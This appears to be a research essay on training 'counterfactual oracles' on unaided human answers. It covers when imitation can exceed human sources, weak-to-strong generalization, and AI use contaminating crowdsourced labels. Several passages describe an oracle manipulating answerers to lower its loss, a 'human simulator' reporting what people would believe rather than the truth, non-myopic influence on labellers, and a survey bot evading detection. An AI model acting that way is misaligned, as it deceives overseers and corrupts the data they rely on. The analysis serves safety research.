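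Besides Proposition 2, which requires the majority vote to beat the best expert, Zhang and colleagues prove two special cases in which the model beats the best expert at a sufficiently low temperature. In Proposition 3, the model learns from one expert who knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random from all the options. In Proposition 4, it learns from several specialists, each of whom is always right in one area and guesses at random elsewhere, and the test questions come from at least two of those areas.

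For example, suppose there are ten specialists, each in one of ten equally common areas, and 20 possible answers to each question. On any question one specialist knows the answer and nine guess, so the correct answer gets a probability of 1/10 + 9/10 × 1/20 = 14.5%, and each wrong answer gets 4.5%. A model that samples from these probabilities is right 14.5% of the time, as often as each specialist is across all the areas. If it always gives the most common answer instead, it is right every time. The proof relies on experts guessing evenly among all the options when they don't know the answer, which real people rarely do.

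Zhang and colleagues used records of about a billion human games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained separate models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. (Higher ratings mean stronger players.) The models were small by current standards, with 50 million parameters, and learned by predicting the next character in the written record of a game. The training data did not include images of the board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate each model, the researchers had it play 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and counted a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

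At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. Both were rated above every player in their training data, the first by nearly 500 points, although the paper elsewhere gives that model's rating as about 1450. The advantage appeared only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

The result also supports the claim that a learner can pool answers across questions. After roughly the fifteenth move, nearly every position in the records occurs only once, so the records show only one player's move for it. A model can find a good move there only by drawing on similar positions. The researchers looked inside a model and found that it had grouped positions partly by which side was winning, though nobody had labelled them that way.

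Most of the improvement came from a few moments in each game. The researchers used Stockfish's estimates of the chance of winning to compare the weakest model's moves at a temperature of 0.001 with 100 moves sampled at a temperature of 1 in the same position. The lower temperature raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. It also raised how often the model chose Stockfish's top-ranked move, from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits the idea that weak players mostly make reasonable moves and occasionally blunder, each in a different place, so a vote removes the blunders that few of them share.

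The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training data were not diverse enough. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes more random errors, so removing those errors would raise their play to about 1500. But a 1500-rated player may not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. If 1500-rated players lose because they all misunderstand the same kinds of position, their most common move in those positions is a mistake, and sampling at a low temperature preserves it.

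To check this, they measured how evenly players' choices were spread over the legal moves in about 3,000 common positions per dataset. The spread was widest in the dataset of players rated up to 1000 and narrowest in the one with a limit of 1500. This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it. The measure covers only positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which come from openings, the early middlegame and endgames, so it leaves out most of the positions where games are decided. Choices may also be narrower because better players find the right move more often. And since no model got clearly past 1500, part of the cause may be that a small network playing without a board cannot do much better.

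The researchers also tested several existing language models, with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, on questions about Wikipedia passages, and lowering the temperature improved accuracy. This shows that the technique can work outside chess, but not that a model can surpass its sources, because the researchers did not compare the models with the people who wrote the training text.

### A hundred experts who are usually wrong

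Researchers can't control how often real chess players make the same mistake, so Abreu and colleagues created simulated experts whose errors they controlled completely. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the names of people, places and other entities with invented ones so that no language model could already know the answers. Each expert believed a fixed share of the facts correctly and had a false belief in place of every other fact, such as the wrong country for a person's birthplace. They drew the errors separately for each expert.

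The researchers turned the experts' beliefs into ten million short paragraphs and trained GPT-2, an early language model, on them. With 100 experts who were each correct on only 20% of the facts, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

The jump occurs because wrong answers split the vote. On a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 experts give the correct answer, while the other 80 scatter over many wrong ones, few of which get more than a handful of votes. A small group may produce no clear winner. With five experts of the same quality, two or more agree on the right answer for only about 26% of facts.

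The same count shows how fragile the result is. If 24 of the 80 mistaken experts had the same false belief, they would outvote the 20 who were right, and the model would learn to give the wrong answer every time, even though the experts' average accuracy would be unchanged. The simulation shows that ordinary training can extract a thin plurality from text full of errors. But because the researchers built independence into it, it provides no evidence about how often real errors are independent, and Abreu and colleagues write that non-experts often share their misconceptions. In other experiments, which a later section covers, they look for ways around this.

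### Questions on which people go wrong together

The clinicians' models, the crowds, the chess players and the simulated experts all depend on errors differing between people, or at least between one person's good and bad days. But people can err in the same direction, even on plain factual questions. In the Zurich experiment, the geometric mean of the students' first estimates was too low on all six questions, by between 12% and 55%. For the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, the mean was 338 kilometres, when the correct figure is 734. Asking more students from the same university would have made the mean more precise without moving it toward 734.

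Professionals who have had the same training tend to make the same errors, which don't cancel. Clinicians who learned to read a questionnaire from the same textbooks will tend to give too much weight to the same scales, and engineers who use the same planning handbook will leave out the same delays. Training also reduces individual carelessness, so a larger proportion of experts' remaining error may be shared. That would fit the smaller gains for experts in the meta-analysis and the failure of the strongest chess model, although neither result establishes it.

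Forecasts have a similar weakness. Analysts who predict next year's profit mostly read the same accounts and news. If a supplier is about to fail and there is no public sign of it, their forecasts will all be wrong in the same direction. For such questions r may be close to 1, and an oracle that averages a thousand analysts will then be hardly more accurate than one of them.

Voting also fails when too few people know the right answer for it to get the most votes. This can happen when a wrong answer is tempting, and the extreme case is a problem that nobody has solved. On an open problem in mathematics, the most common honest answer is probably "I don't know", and an oracle that reports the most common answer will give it every time. Zhang and colleagues claim only that low temperatures remove errors, and say their chess results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human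 expert.

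## Can the oracle answer questions that none of its human answerers could?

Averaging and voting can only blend or select answers that people already give. To solve a problem that none of its answerers could solve, an oracle would have to get something from its training that no single answerer put in. Cunningham describes four ways this could happen when a machine learns to imitate people. The first is specialization. People tend to write about what they know, so a system that predicts the typical answer will sound like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on insects. The second is interpolation, which combines facts that different people hold. Third, a machine may have better priors, or starting assumptions, and so find a pattern in the data that people missed. Fourth, it may exploit tacit knowledge, the judgments that people make well without being able to explain how.

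Cunningham was mainly writing about language models, which learn from text that people chose to write. An oracle's operators instead decide who answers which questions. Any kind of question that users often ask will eventually come up in a training episode and receive a human answer. These differences change which of the four gains the oracle can keep.

### Two engineers and a repair neither has seen

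In Cunningham's model, a question is a list of attributes, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is a weighted sum of them:

a = q₁w₁ + q₂w₂ + q₃w₃.

Nobody observes the weights directly. People see the correct answers to a few questions and work out the weights as well as they can.

Suppose the question is how many days late a bridge repair will finish. In this invented example, the average repair finishes 10 days late (w₁ = 10, and q₁ is always +1). Winter adds 4 days and summer subtracts 4 (w₂ = 4). An old bridge adds 2 days and a new one subtracts 2 (w₃ = 2). Ann has repaired only old bridges, in both seasons, and Ben has worked only in winter, on both kinds of bridge.

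Ann has seen delays of 16 and 8 days, so she knows that the season shifts the delay by 4 days either way. She also knows that w₁ + w₃ = 12, but not the value of each weight. The people in the model start with the same vague belief about every weight, so she splits the 12 evenly, 6 and 6. Ben has seen delays of 16 and 12 days, so he knows that age shifts the delay by 2 days either way and that w₁ + w₂ = 14, which he splits into 7 and 7.

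Then someone asks about a new bridge in summer. Ann's estimate is 6 − 4 − 6 = −4, or four days early, and Ben's is 7 − 7 − 2 = −2. A learner trained on everything Ann and Ben have seen has three equations for three unknowns, so it recovers all the weights and correctly answers 10 − 4 − 2 = 4, or four days late.

| Repair | Correct answer | Ann | Ben | Learner, if each records only what they have seen | Learner, if both answer everything |
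|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old bridge, winter | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Old bridge, summer | 8 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| New bridge, winter | 12 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| New bridge, summer | 4 | −4 | −2 | 4 | −3 |

The learner succeeds because the effects of season and age add together. If summer work caused a problem specific to new bridges, neither engineer's records would show it, and the answer of 4 would be wrong. Real examples are also hard to find. In 2023, Cunningham knew of no clear-cut question that a language model could answer but no person could. A model might be able to translate between two languages when nobody speaks both, but Cunningham had seen no explicit confirmation of this.

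In the last column, Ann and Ben answer every question, whatever their experience. Cunningham conjectures that the learner then learns the average of their weights. This is true for squared loss, because the best reply to each question is the mean of the two answers, and the mean of two weighted sums is the weighted sum with averaged weights (here 6.5, 5.5 and 4). The learner now does worse than Ann on old bridges in summer and worse than Ben on new bridges in winter. It also no longer correctly answers the question that neither of them could.

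### Who answers which question

Abreu and colleagues state the condition behind specialization as a theorem about two experts, a and b. Let r(a) be the score that expert a can expect on a question, and let g(a) be the share of the answers to that question that come from a. A model that reproduces the mixture of their answers can beat both experts only if

E[(r(a) − r(b)) × (g(a) − g(b))] > 0,

where E averages over the test questions. In other words, people must on the whole answer more often where they are more accurate.

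Suppose Ann is right on half of all questions and Ben on the other half. If each supplies 90% of the labels in their own half, an oracle that samples from the human answers is right 90% of the time, while Ann and Ben are each right 50% of the time. With equal shares, g(a) − g(b) is zero everywhere and the oracle is also right 50% of the time. If each supplies only 10% of the labels in their own half, the oracle does worse than either of them. Cunningham thinks this may happen with conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, where the most talkative people are often the least accurate. An oracle can meet the condition and still not beat both people, because the proof adds the inequality for beating Ann to the one for beating Ben, and the sum can be positive when only one of them holds.

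To test the idea, Abreu and colleagues divided their database of invented facts into 5,000 areas and gave each simulated expert more knowledge of some areas than of others. An expert who was right about a fraction s of an area wrote down each fact from it with probability αs + (1 − α). At α = 1, experts wrote about each area in proportion to their knowledge of it, and at α = 0 they wrote about all areas equally. Each expert knew 1% of the database in some runs and 10% in others. With enough experts, the model answered almost perfectly, and its accuracy rose with α.

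The experiment only covered values of α from 0.8 to 1. Even at 0.8, an expert writes about an area they know perfectly five times as often as one they know nothing about. If an operator hands out questions at random, α is 0, far below the tested range. Cunningham sees a milder form of this in commercial language models, which developers refine on answers written by paid raters. This training improves most test results but moves the model toward what non-experts would write, and perhaps away from niche knowledge.

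Operators could avoid this by sorting questions by subject, or by letting an answerer pass a question on to someone who knows more. They would need to know fairly well who is competent at what, and the choice of answerer must not depend on the oracle's stored answer. The label would then be the specialist's answer, so the oracle would keep this gain however long it trained. With perfect sorting, it would match the best person on every question, which would meet the super-strong standard and give it a wider range of expertise than any one person has. It would still be unable to answer questions that none of the specialists could.

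### Joining facts from different experts

Abreu and colleagues tested interpolation on questions that require two facts, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film received. They simulated experts who each knew a single area and never wrote anything false. One expert knew who wrote the film, and another knew which award that writer won. A language model with a billion parameters learned from six million paragraphs of single facts and 80,000 two-step facts whose halves both lay within one expert's area. The researchers then asked it two-step questions whose halves lay in different areas, which no expert could have answered.

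The model got 34% of these right. Always guessing the most common answer of the right type, such as the most common award, gets about 20%. Rewording the single-fact paragraphs in several ways raised the score to 37%. When the researchers trained the model to name the screenwriter first and then the award, it scored above 60%. They point out that writing out the middle step turns the problem back into specialization, because for each half there is an expert who knows it.

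The model recalled single facts almost perfectly, so it usually had both facts it needed but failed to combine them. Abreu and colleagues had argued that a learner biased toward simple solutions will combine facts once that takes less storage than memorizing every two-step answer. The database held about 54,500 single facts, well below the 80,000 two-step facts in training, so combining should have been the simpler solution unless the procedure for doing it took a lot of storage itself. A bias toward simplicity is evidently not enough on its own to make a model combine facts.

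### Why further training removes the gain

In that experiment, none of the test questions appeared in the training data. An oracle, however, is trained on a random sample of the questions people ask, so questions that require combining knowledge are as common among its labeled examples as they are in use.

Suppose the oracle has learned from Ann and Ben's experience and answers 4 for the new bridge in summer. A training episode then asks about a repair of this kind, and one of the two, chosen at random, writes the label, which will be −4 or −2. The expected squared loss is (8² + 6²)/2 = 50 for the oracle's answer of 4, but only 1 for an answer of −3. The difference of 49 is the usual penalty on true answers, the square of the 7-day error in the engineers' average.

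Interpolation therefore helps the oracle only where its training data has gaps, because there it has not yet been trained on what people would say. A perfectly trained oracle would answer −3, so interpolation does not raise the capability ceiling. Sorting questions by specialist is different, because the better answer is the label and more training reinforces it. This reasoning comes from the definition of a training episode, not from an experiment.

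The gain could last a long time in practice. Suppose one question in 1,000 needs facts from two specialities, and the operators label one question in 100,000, the rate Christiano suggested. After 100 million questions they have 1,000 labels, and about one of them is for such a question. The oracle has had little direct practice at reproducing people's answers to these questions. It might still learn what people would say from other evidence, since every label reflects what a single person knows, and an oracle that has read a great deal of human writing will have a fair idea of what bridge engineers don't know. Ann and Ben could also write 4 if they shared what they know, which would make the better answer the label (a later section covers teams).

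### Better assumptions and unspoken skill

Better priors have the same difficulty. Suppose astronomical records contain a cycle that no astronomer has noticed. Cunningham compares two ways of getting a language model to reveal it. One is to ask where Venus will be on 16 June, and the other is to have the model complete a sentence reporting where observers saw Venus on that date. A model that has found the cycle should answer the question with what astronomers believe, but complete the sentence with the planet's real position, because observation logs record what people saw.

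Unaided human answers to such a question are what people believe before they look, so an oracle trained on them is always in the same position as the model that receives the direct question. Better priors could help it predict the astronomers' mistaken theory more precisely, but giving the planet's true position would raise its loss.

Tacit knowledge is a more promising source of such answers. Cunningham observes that people can often recognize a good text or picture without being able to produce one. An editor, for example, may be able to rate the clarity of any leaflet but not say what makes a leaflet clear. A leaflet with 20 features that can each take two forms has 1,048,576 possible versions, too many for her to read. An oracle that predicts her ratings could rate them all, and a simple program could pick the highest. Each rating would be only as good as hers, so it would agree with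 the training target, but she could not have found the highest-rated leaflet herself.

Cunningham's closest real example is a system that learned to summarize texts from people's ratings of summaries. Readers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, though the human writers may not have been aiming for the qualities the raters rewarded.

In a search like this, the version with the highest predicted rating is often one that the oracle or the editor overrates, and this becomes more likely as the program tries more versions. If the editor rates how convincing a leaflet is, the winner may be the one that best misleads her. The versions also have to come from somewhere other than the oracle. If the oracle wrote them, the editor's labels would depend on its output and the protection would be lost.

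### Answering honestly or predicting the human

Paul Christiano has long distinguished between a system that reports what it has worked out and one that gives the answer a person would give. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difference with a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after a complicated series of actions. If those actions include tampering with the camera, the system must represent the tampering somewhere to predict the footage. Its developers want to ask it whether the diamond is still there, so they train a part of it, the reporter, on answers that people give after watching footage.

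Training could produce two very different reporters. The direct translator converts what the system has worked out about the vault into human terms. The human simulator predicts and reports what a person would believe after watching the same footage. They give the same answers as long as people can see what happened. If a doctored picture hides a theft, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

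As with any training on human labels, the two reporters score equally on questions people label correctly, and the human simulator scores higher on questions they label wrongly. Christiano and colleagues mostly set wrong labels aside because they already worry that training on correct labels could produce either reporter.

When an oracle is trained on unaided human answers, some of its labels are wrong. For the new bridge in summer, training therefore favours the human simulator, which answers −3, over the direct translator, which answers 4. Rewording the question doesn't help, because an engineer still supplies the label even if the user asks how late the repair will really be, regardless of what engineers think.

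*A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* gives another reason to expect a human simulator. An AI that already has to predict people can reuse that machinery to answer questions, while honest answers may require new machinery to translate its own model of the world into language. This oracle's only job is to predict people, so it will certainly have the machinery to do that.

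The oracle may well have worked out the truth, since knowing how repairs really go and which repairs each engineer has seen helps it predict Ann and Ben accurately. But the scheme provides no way to extract this knowledge. A comment under *true answers from ai* makes the same point about a similar proposal, which hides a learner's output while people collect the training data. That method gives access only to the predictions of a learner trained on that particular objective, not to the beliefs of an arbitrary learner.

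### Strong models with weak teachers

Whether a capable model really copies its teachers' mistakes is something researchers can test. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did so at OpenAI with small language models in the role of human teachers. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, which gave its accuracy without a weak teacher. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

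PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the large model trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 50%. A student that copies its teacher perfectly has a PGR of zero.

The students nearly always beat their teachers. On 22 sets of language tasks, a GPT-4 model with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 (a model from 2019) typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers, but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10%.

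An oracle's gain over its fallible answerers depends on incomplete training. Burns and colleagues write that fitting the weak labels on infinite data "should result in perfect imitation, and a PGR of zero", meaning that the student would do no better than its teacher. They saw signs of this even with limited data. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR on language tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels. The students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. If a teacher is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must be repeating the teacher's mistakes on at least 10% of questions.

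However, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that large models have trouble fitting other models' errors from a limited number of examples. They also warn that human errors may be easier to copy, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Their students had also been trained on human text that probably covered many of the tasks, so the weak labels only had to bring out existing knowledge. An oracle would have no such text for an unsolved problem, though in a separate experiment with image models, a student surpassed a weak teacher without ever having been trained on a correct label.

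The researchers got better results by adding a term to the loss that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they differed from the teacher's label. With the largest student and the weakest teacher, this raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. An oracle could be trained with such a term without anyone reading its answers. But it would no longer be trained to match human answers, and the extra term rewards confidence equally whether the answer is right or wrong.

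Later theory mostly attributes the students' gains to something that keeps them from fully learning the teacher's labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual candidates: the student has greater capacity than the teacher, is more strongly regularized (pushed to stay simple), or stops training before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) advises against training too long on weak labels. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse a simple network in which the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to about a hundredth. The student gains less, or nothing, at other stopping times, which matters for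 an oracle that learns online because it never stops training.

For squared loss and simple linear learners, Li and Cai (2026) show in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that the student inherits exactly the part of its teachers' error that it can represent. In the bridge-repair example, suppose all four kinds of repair are equally common, specialists answer the three familiar questions correctly, and the average answer to the fourth is −3 instead of 4. An oracle that can only add up separate effects for season and age cannot fit all four answers. Its best fit gives −1.25 for the fourth question and is off by 1.75 days on each of the other three. Its average squared error is 9.19, compared with 12.25 for the average answers it learned from. An oracle that can also represent the combination of season and age fits all four answers, including the −3, so it does no better than those averages.

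A very capable oracle could represent nearly any pattern in human error, so on this account it has the least to gain in the long run. This is compatible with the finding that larger students copied fewer mistakes, because capacity determines what a student can eventually copy, but how much it has copied so far depends on the number of labels.

In experiments since 2023, students trained on a weak teacher's labels have still fallen short of models trained on correct answers, according to *Trust Functions* (2026). The paper also reports that confidently wrong labels greatly harm the student's performance when the questions change, and it proposes learning which of the teacher's labels to trust.

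*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests a task at which language models far exceed people. Five annotators labelled examples, and their accuracy on the test questions was 60%. Prompting a model with human labels failed to bring out its full ability. A method that uses no human labels reached 80%, as good as training on correct labels. The method looks for a set of labels that are consistent with one another and that the model can predict from one another.

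The method finds whatever concept is most prominent in the model, which may not be the one the user wants. It failed when the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that data may contain features that people cannot detect and that are more prominent to the model than truth. In a model trained for years to predict human answers, "what people would say" could easily be such a feature.

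Li and Cai show why it is hard to do without any correct labels. If the truth were higher by some amount and every teacher's error lower by the same amount, the answers would be unchanged, so disagreement between teachers cannot be used to estimate the error they share. A modest number of correct labels may be enough to weight the teachers, since the number needed depends on the number of teachers and not on the size of the student. But reweighting cannot remove an error that all the teachers share, because the weights add up to one.

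## Can independent, unaided human answers still be obtained?

The calculations so far have treated unaided human answers as something that operators can simply order. In practice, operators have to find people who will work on a question without AI when a chatbot is a few clicks away. The answers must also be independent in three ways:

- From the oracle's own answer. If answerers learn what the oracle wrote, it can lower its loss by influencing them, and the incentive to manipulate returns.
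- From other AI systems. A chatbot may pass on text or views that came from the oracle, so the oracle's influence returns indirectly. If many answerers consult the same chatbot, its mistakes also become shared error, which averaging cannot remove.
- From one another. If answerers copy or persuade each other, their errors become correlated and averaging gains less. The protection against manipulation survives.

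Showing people the oracle's answer distorts training even if most of them ignore it. Suppose again that unaided answers about the bridge repair average 110 days, with a standard deviation of 30, but that some analysts copy the oracle's answer. If it is 110, a fifth of the analysts copy it. If it is 120, two fifths do, because the longer estimate sounds more convincing. Copied answers add no loss, so the expected loss is 0.8 × 900 = 720 for an answer of 110, but only 0.6 × (10² + 900) = 600 for an answer of 120. Training therefore favours 120, although it is further from both the truth and what people think unaided.

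### How often paid answerers use AI

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) reports an early estimate of how often workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, used language models to do their work. Around 1 June 2023, 44 workers summarized abstracts of medical papers for a dollar each. The researchers had trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people wrote for a 2019 study. It attributed between 33% and 46% of the 46 new summaries to a language model, depending on the threshold used. Because there were so few summaries, the 95% confidence intervals together span 20% to 61%.

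A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task with 168 workers on Prolific, a site that supplies research participants, and again estimated that about a third used a language model. In a further test with 720 more workers, asking them directly not to use one and showing the abstract as an image they could not copy reduced the estimated share from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking workers afterwards was unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 identified by the strongest clues, such as stray text from the ChatGPT website, admitted using a model.

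Studies from 2025 found less AI use on Prolific, though their tasks were different. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared the keystrokes of 928 participants with the text they submitted. Despite deterrents, about 9% submitted answers that suggested help from AI or another person. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy, and estimated AI use at under 10% on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They detected no AI use among the 50 Prolific participants they asked to avoid it. Blocking copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk lowered data quality. They could not confirm which answers came from a language model.

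Software can also complete a survey without a person. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built such a program on an OpenAI model. It invents a consistent person, types with plausible mistakes, and passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the questions that researchers use to catch bots and inattentive people. One question included instructions for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time.

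Westwood showed that such programs can work, but not how common they are. To measure that, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and kept the five best tests. Only 2.4% of those people failed any of the five. Among about 900 respondents from seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk.

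The preprint *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) reports much lower rates. It covers 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and estimates that AI agents made up 11–16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. Prolific funded the work and employs its lead author, Andrew Gordon. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood objected that outsiders cannot verify the result because Prolific has not released its detector. In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, including Gordon, complain that Westwood withheld the code for the survey-taking program and that Westwood's paper conflates people who get help from a language model with software that acts alone.

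An oracle's operators could exclude bots by hiring people they know. People who secretly get help are a greater problem, because their answers are not unaided either and, as Zhang, Walatka and colleagues acknowledge, detection tests may miss them. Higher pay could make this worse. An expert agent designer who knew all the tests in that study built a program that they never detected, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. An expert's answer to a hard question might earn hundreds of dollars, so a similar running cost would not deter anyone.

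Operators who judge answerers by the quality of their work may select the ones who cheat. The summaries that the Prolific classifier attributed to language models kept 40.1% of the essential keywords, compared with 31.2% for the others. In the keystroke study, the suspected cheaters outperformed the other participants by up to 1.5 standard deviations.

### Professionals who do not want to work without AI

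Skilled people may openly refuse to do unaided work. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, started an experiment in August 2025 on how much AI speeds up software developers. The developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers and paid them $50 an hour.

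A growing share of developers declined to join METR's experiment because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said that they held back some tasks for the same reason. Some were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. METR thinks that paying less than the $150 an hour it had offered in an earlier study contributed, but it mainly blames the developers' higher expectations of AI. It concluded that the experiment gave an unreliable measure of the speedup from AI.

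If an oracle's answerers behaved like this, they would skip the questions that are most tedious without AI. A capable oracle could work out which questions those are, so random selection would protect users less. The remaining answerers might also be unusual, because people happy to work without AI may know less about it or differ in other ways that affect their mistakes.

### Answers that grow more alike

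Summaries that the Prolific classifier attributed to language models were also more alike, scoring 45.6% on a similarity measure, compared with 27.1% for the rest. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) likewise found that language models' answers to survey questions were less varied and more positive than people's.

A shared source of facts can make answers similar in both wording and errors, though similar wording alone does not show that the errors are similar. Suppose the bridge repair actually takes 100 days, 30% of the analysts submit one chatbot's estimate, and the rest give answers that average 110. If the chatbot's estimate is 140, the labels average 119, and an oracle that reports this average has a squared error of 361, compared with 100 if it reported the other analysts' average. If the chatbot's estimate is 100, the labels average 107 and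 the squared error falls to 49. AI help can therefore raise or lower the oracle's capability ceiling, but in both cases the ceiling depends on the chatbot, and the labels are open to AI influence.

Banning AI for the day does not undo what people have already absorbed from it. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) call this residual spillover. They cite evidence that people's speech has changed since ChatGPT appeared, that AI-suggested wording affects how people write afterwards, and that brief use of a language model reduces the diversity of people's ideas and hinders their later unaided work.

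None of this shows that people's factual errors have become more correlated, but they could. If engineers spend years asking the same chatbot how much delay to allow for, they absorb its misjudgments. Suppose this adds 5 days to every engineer's estimate. The average unaided answer rises from 110 to 115 days, and the oracle's squared error rises from 100 to 225, even though every engineer has obeyed the ban.

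The bad advice could also have come from the oracle itself. Armstrong's independence condition requires only that, for a fixed history h, the label not depend on the oracle's current answer. That history includes what people learned from the oracle's earlier answers, so the condition can hold even while the oracle gradually influences the people who provide the labels. An oracle that minimizes only its current loss gains nothing from this influence, but one that also minimizes loss in later episodes could teach its readers to think in predictable ways.

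Commenters under *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* call this concern for later episodes non-myopia, and disagree about whether training would produce it. One argued that online gradient descent, which adjusts the system after each episode to reduce that episode's loss, should lead away from systems that give less accurate answers now to lower their loss later. Another replied that training might produce non-myopic systems anyway, if they are simpler or easier to find.

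### Several oracles that hide only their own answers

In another comment under Dai's post, a reader argued that oracles with different owners will learn from each other and eventually make manipulative predictions unless the owners coordinate on the same random draw. In a training episode, an owner hides their own oracle's answer, but other oracles' answers to the same question may be public. Dai vaguely agreed and asked for a specific example. The reader said they had no detailed model and suggested only that several groups might independently build oracles to predict the stock market.

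For example, one fictional company in the counterfactual-oracle experiment earns 6 if the public sees no forecast, and 4.2 plus 60% of the forecast if the public sees one. Suppose two oracles forecast its profit, the public responds to the average of the forecasts it sees, and each oracle's owner rarely hides its answer. Both oracles start by forecasting 6. When the first oracle's answer is hidden, the second's is almost always public, so the company earns 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The first oracle learns to predict 7.8, and the second learns the same from training episodes in which its own answer is hidden. Their forecasts then rise to 8.88, 9.53, and eventually close to 10.5.

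Erasure was supposed to prevent that self-confirming prediction, but the oracles still reach it, even though neither ever trains on an episode in which someone has read that oracle's answer. Oracles trained on analysts' forecasts would also reach self-confirming predictions if the analysts accounted for the effect of the published forecast, as competent analysts should.

The example supports only part of the objection. Neither oracle can improve its score by changing the other's labels, so training does not reward either for manipulation. Their answers drift to 10.5 because each oracle accurately predicts a world in which people read the other's answers. An incentive to manipulate could return if the two were copies of one model and each treated the other's accuracy as its own.

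### Keeping the answerers unaided

Asking people not to use AI and blocking copy-paste are easy and reduce AI use, but they don't reliably end it and can lower the quality of answers. Even the Prolific workers whose summaries looked human kept fewer keywords after a direct request not to use a language model. Blocking paste also removes one of the best clues for detecting AI use.

A supervised room without network access is much stricter. Rilla and colleagues consider live supervision the most reliable form of verification, but warn that it takes far more staff time. An oracle's operators could afford it if they needed few labels. At METR's earlier rate of $150 an hour, a label that takes an eight-hour day costs $1,200 in pay. If operators label one question in 100,000, that averages 1.2 cents per question across all questions. Supervisors and equipment would add to that, and operators might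 have to pay more to recruit people who dislike working without AI. METR is considering higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments.

The room also cuts people off from ordinary sources. An analyst can hardly forecast a company's profit without its recent accounts, so the operators would have to supply documents and check them for AI-written text. Checking is easy for an old engineering manual and much harder for last week's news. The room also can't remove what the analyst has already learned from AI.

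Answers that people wrote before chatbots came into use avoid this last problem. For this reason, Veselovsky and colleagues used the 2019 summaries as examples of genuine human writing. Where an archive exists, it costs little, and its answers cannot depend on later AI systems. But it contains no answers to new questions, so operators who train on it lose the protection of drawing labels at random from live questions. The archive may also have been in the oracle's earlier training data, in which case the oracle could repeat the answers from memory.

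Old answers may be more useful for measuring spillover. Operators could ask people the archived questions in a supervised room today and check whether their errors agree with one another more closely than the original answerers' errors did. A difference could have other causes, such as changes in education or general knowledge, but close agreement on false claims that chatbots make would be a warning sign of spillover.

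A shared random draw addresses the problem of several oracles. If two owners each hide one answer in 100,000 and draw separately, they will both hide their answers to the same question only once in 10 billion. With a shared draw, they hide both answers once in 100,000 questions, and the oracles train only on those questions. In the example of the two oracles, each then trains on a profit of 6 and learns to predict 6.

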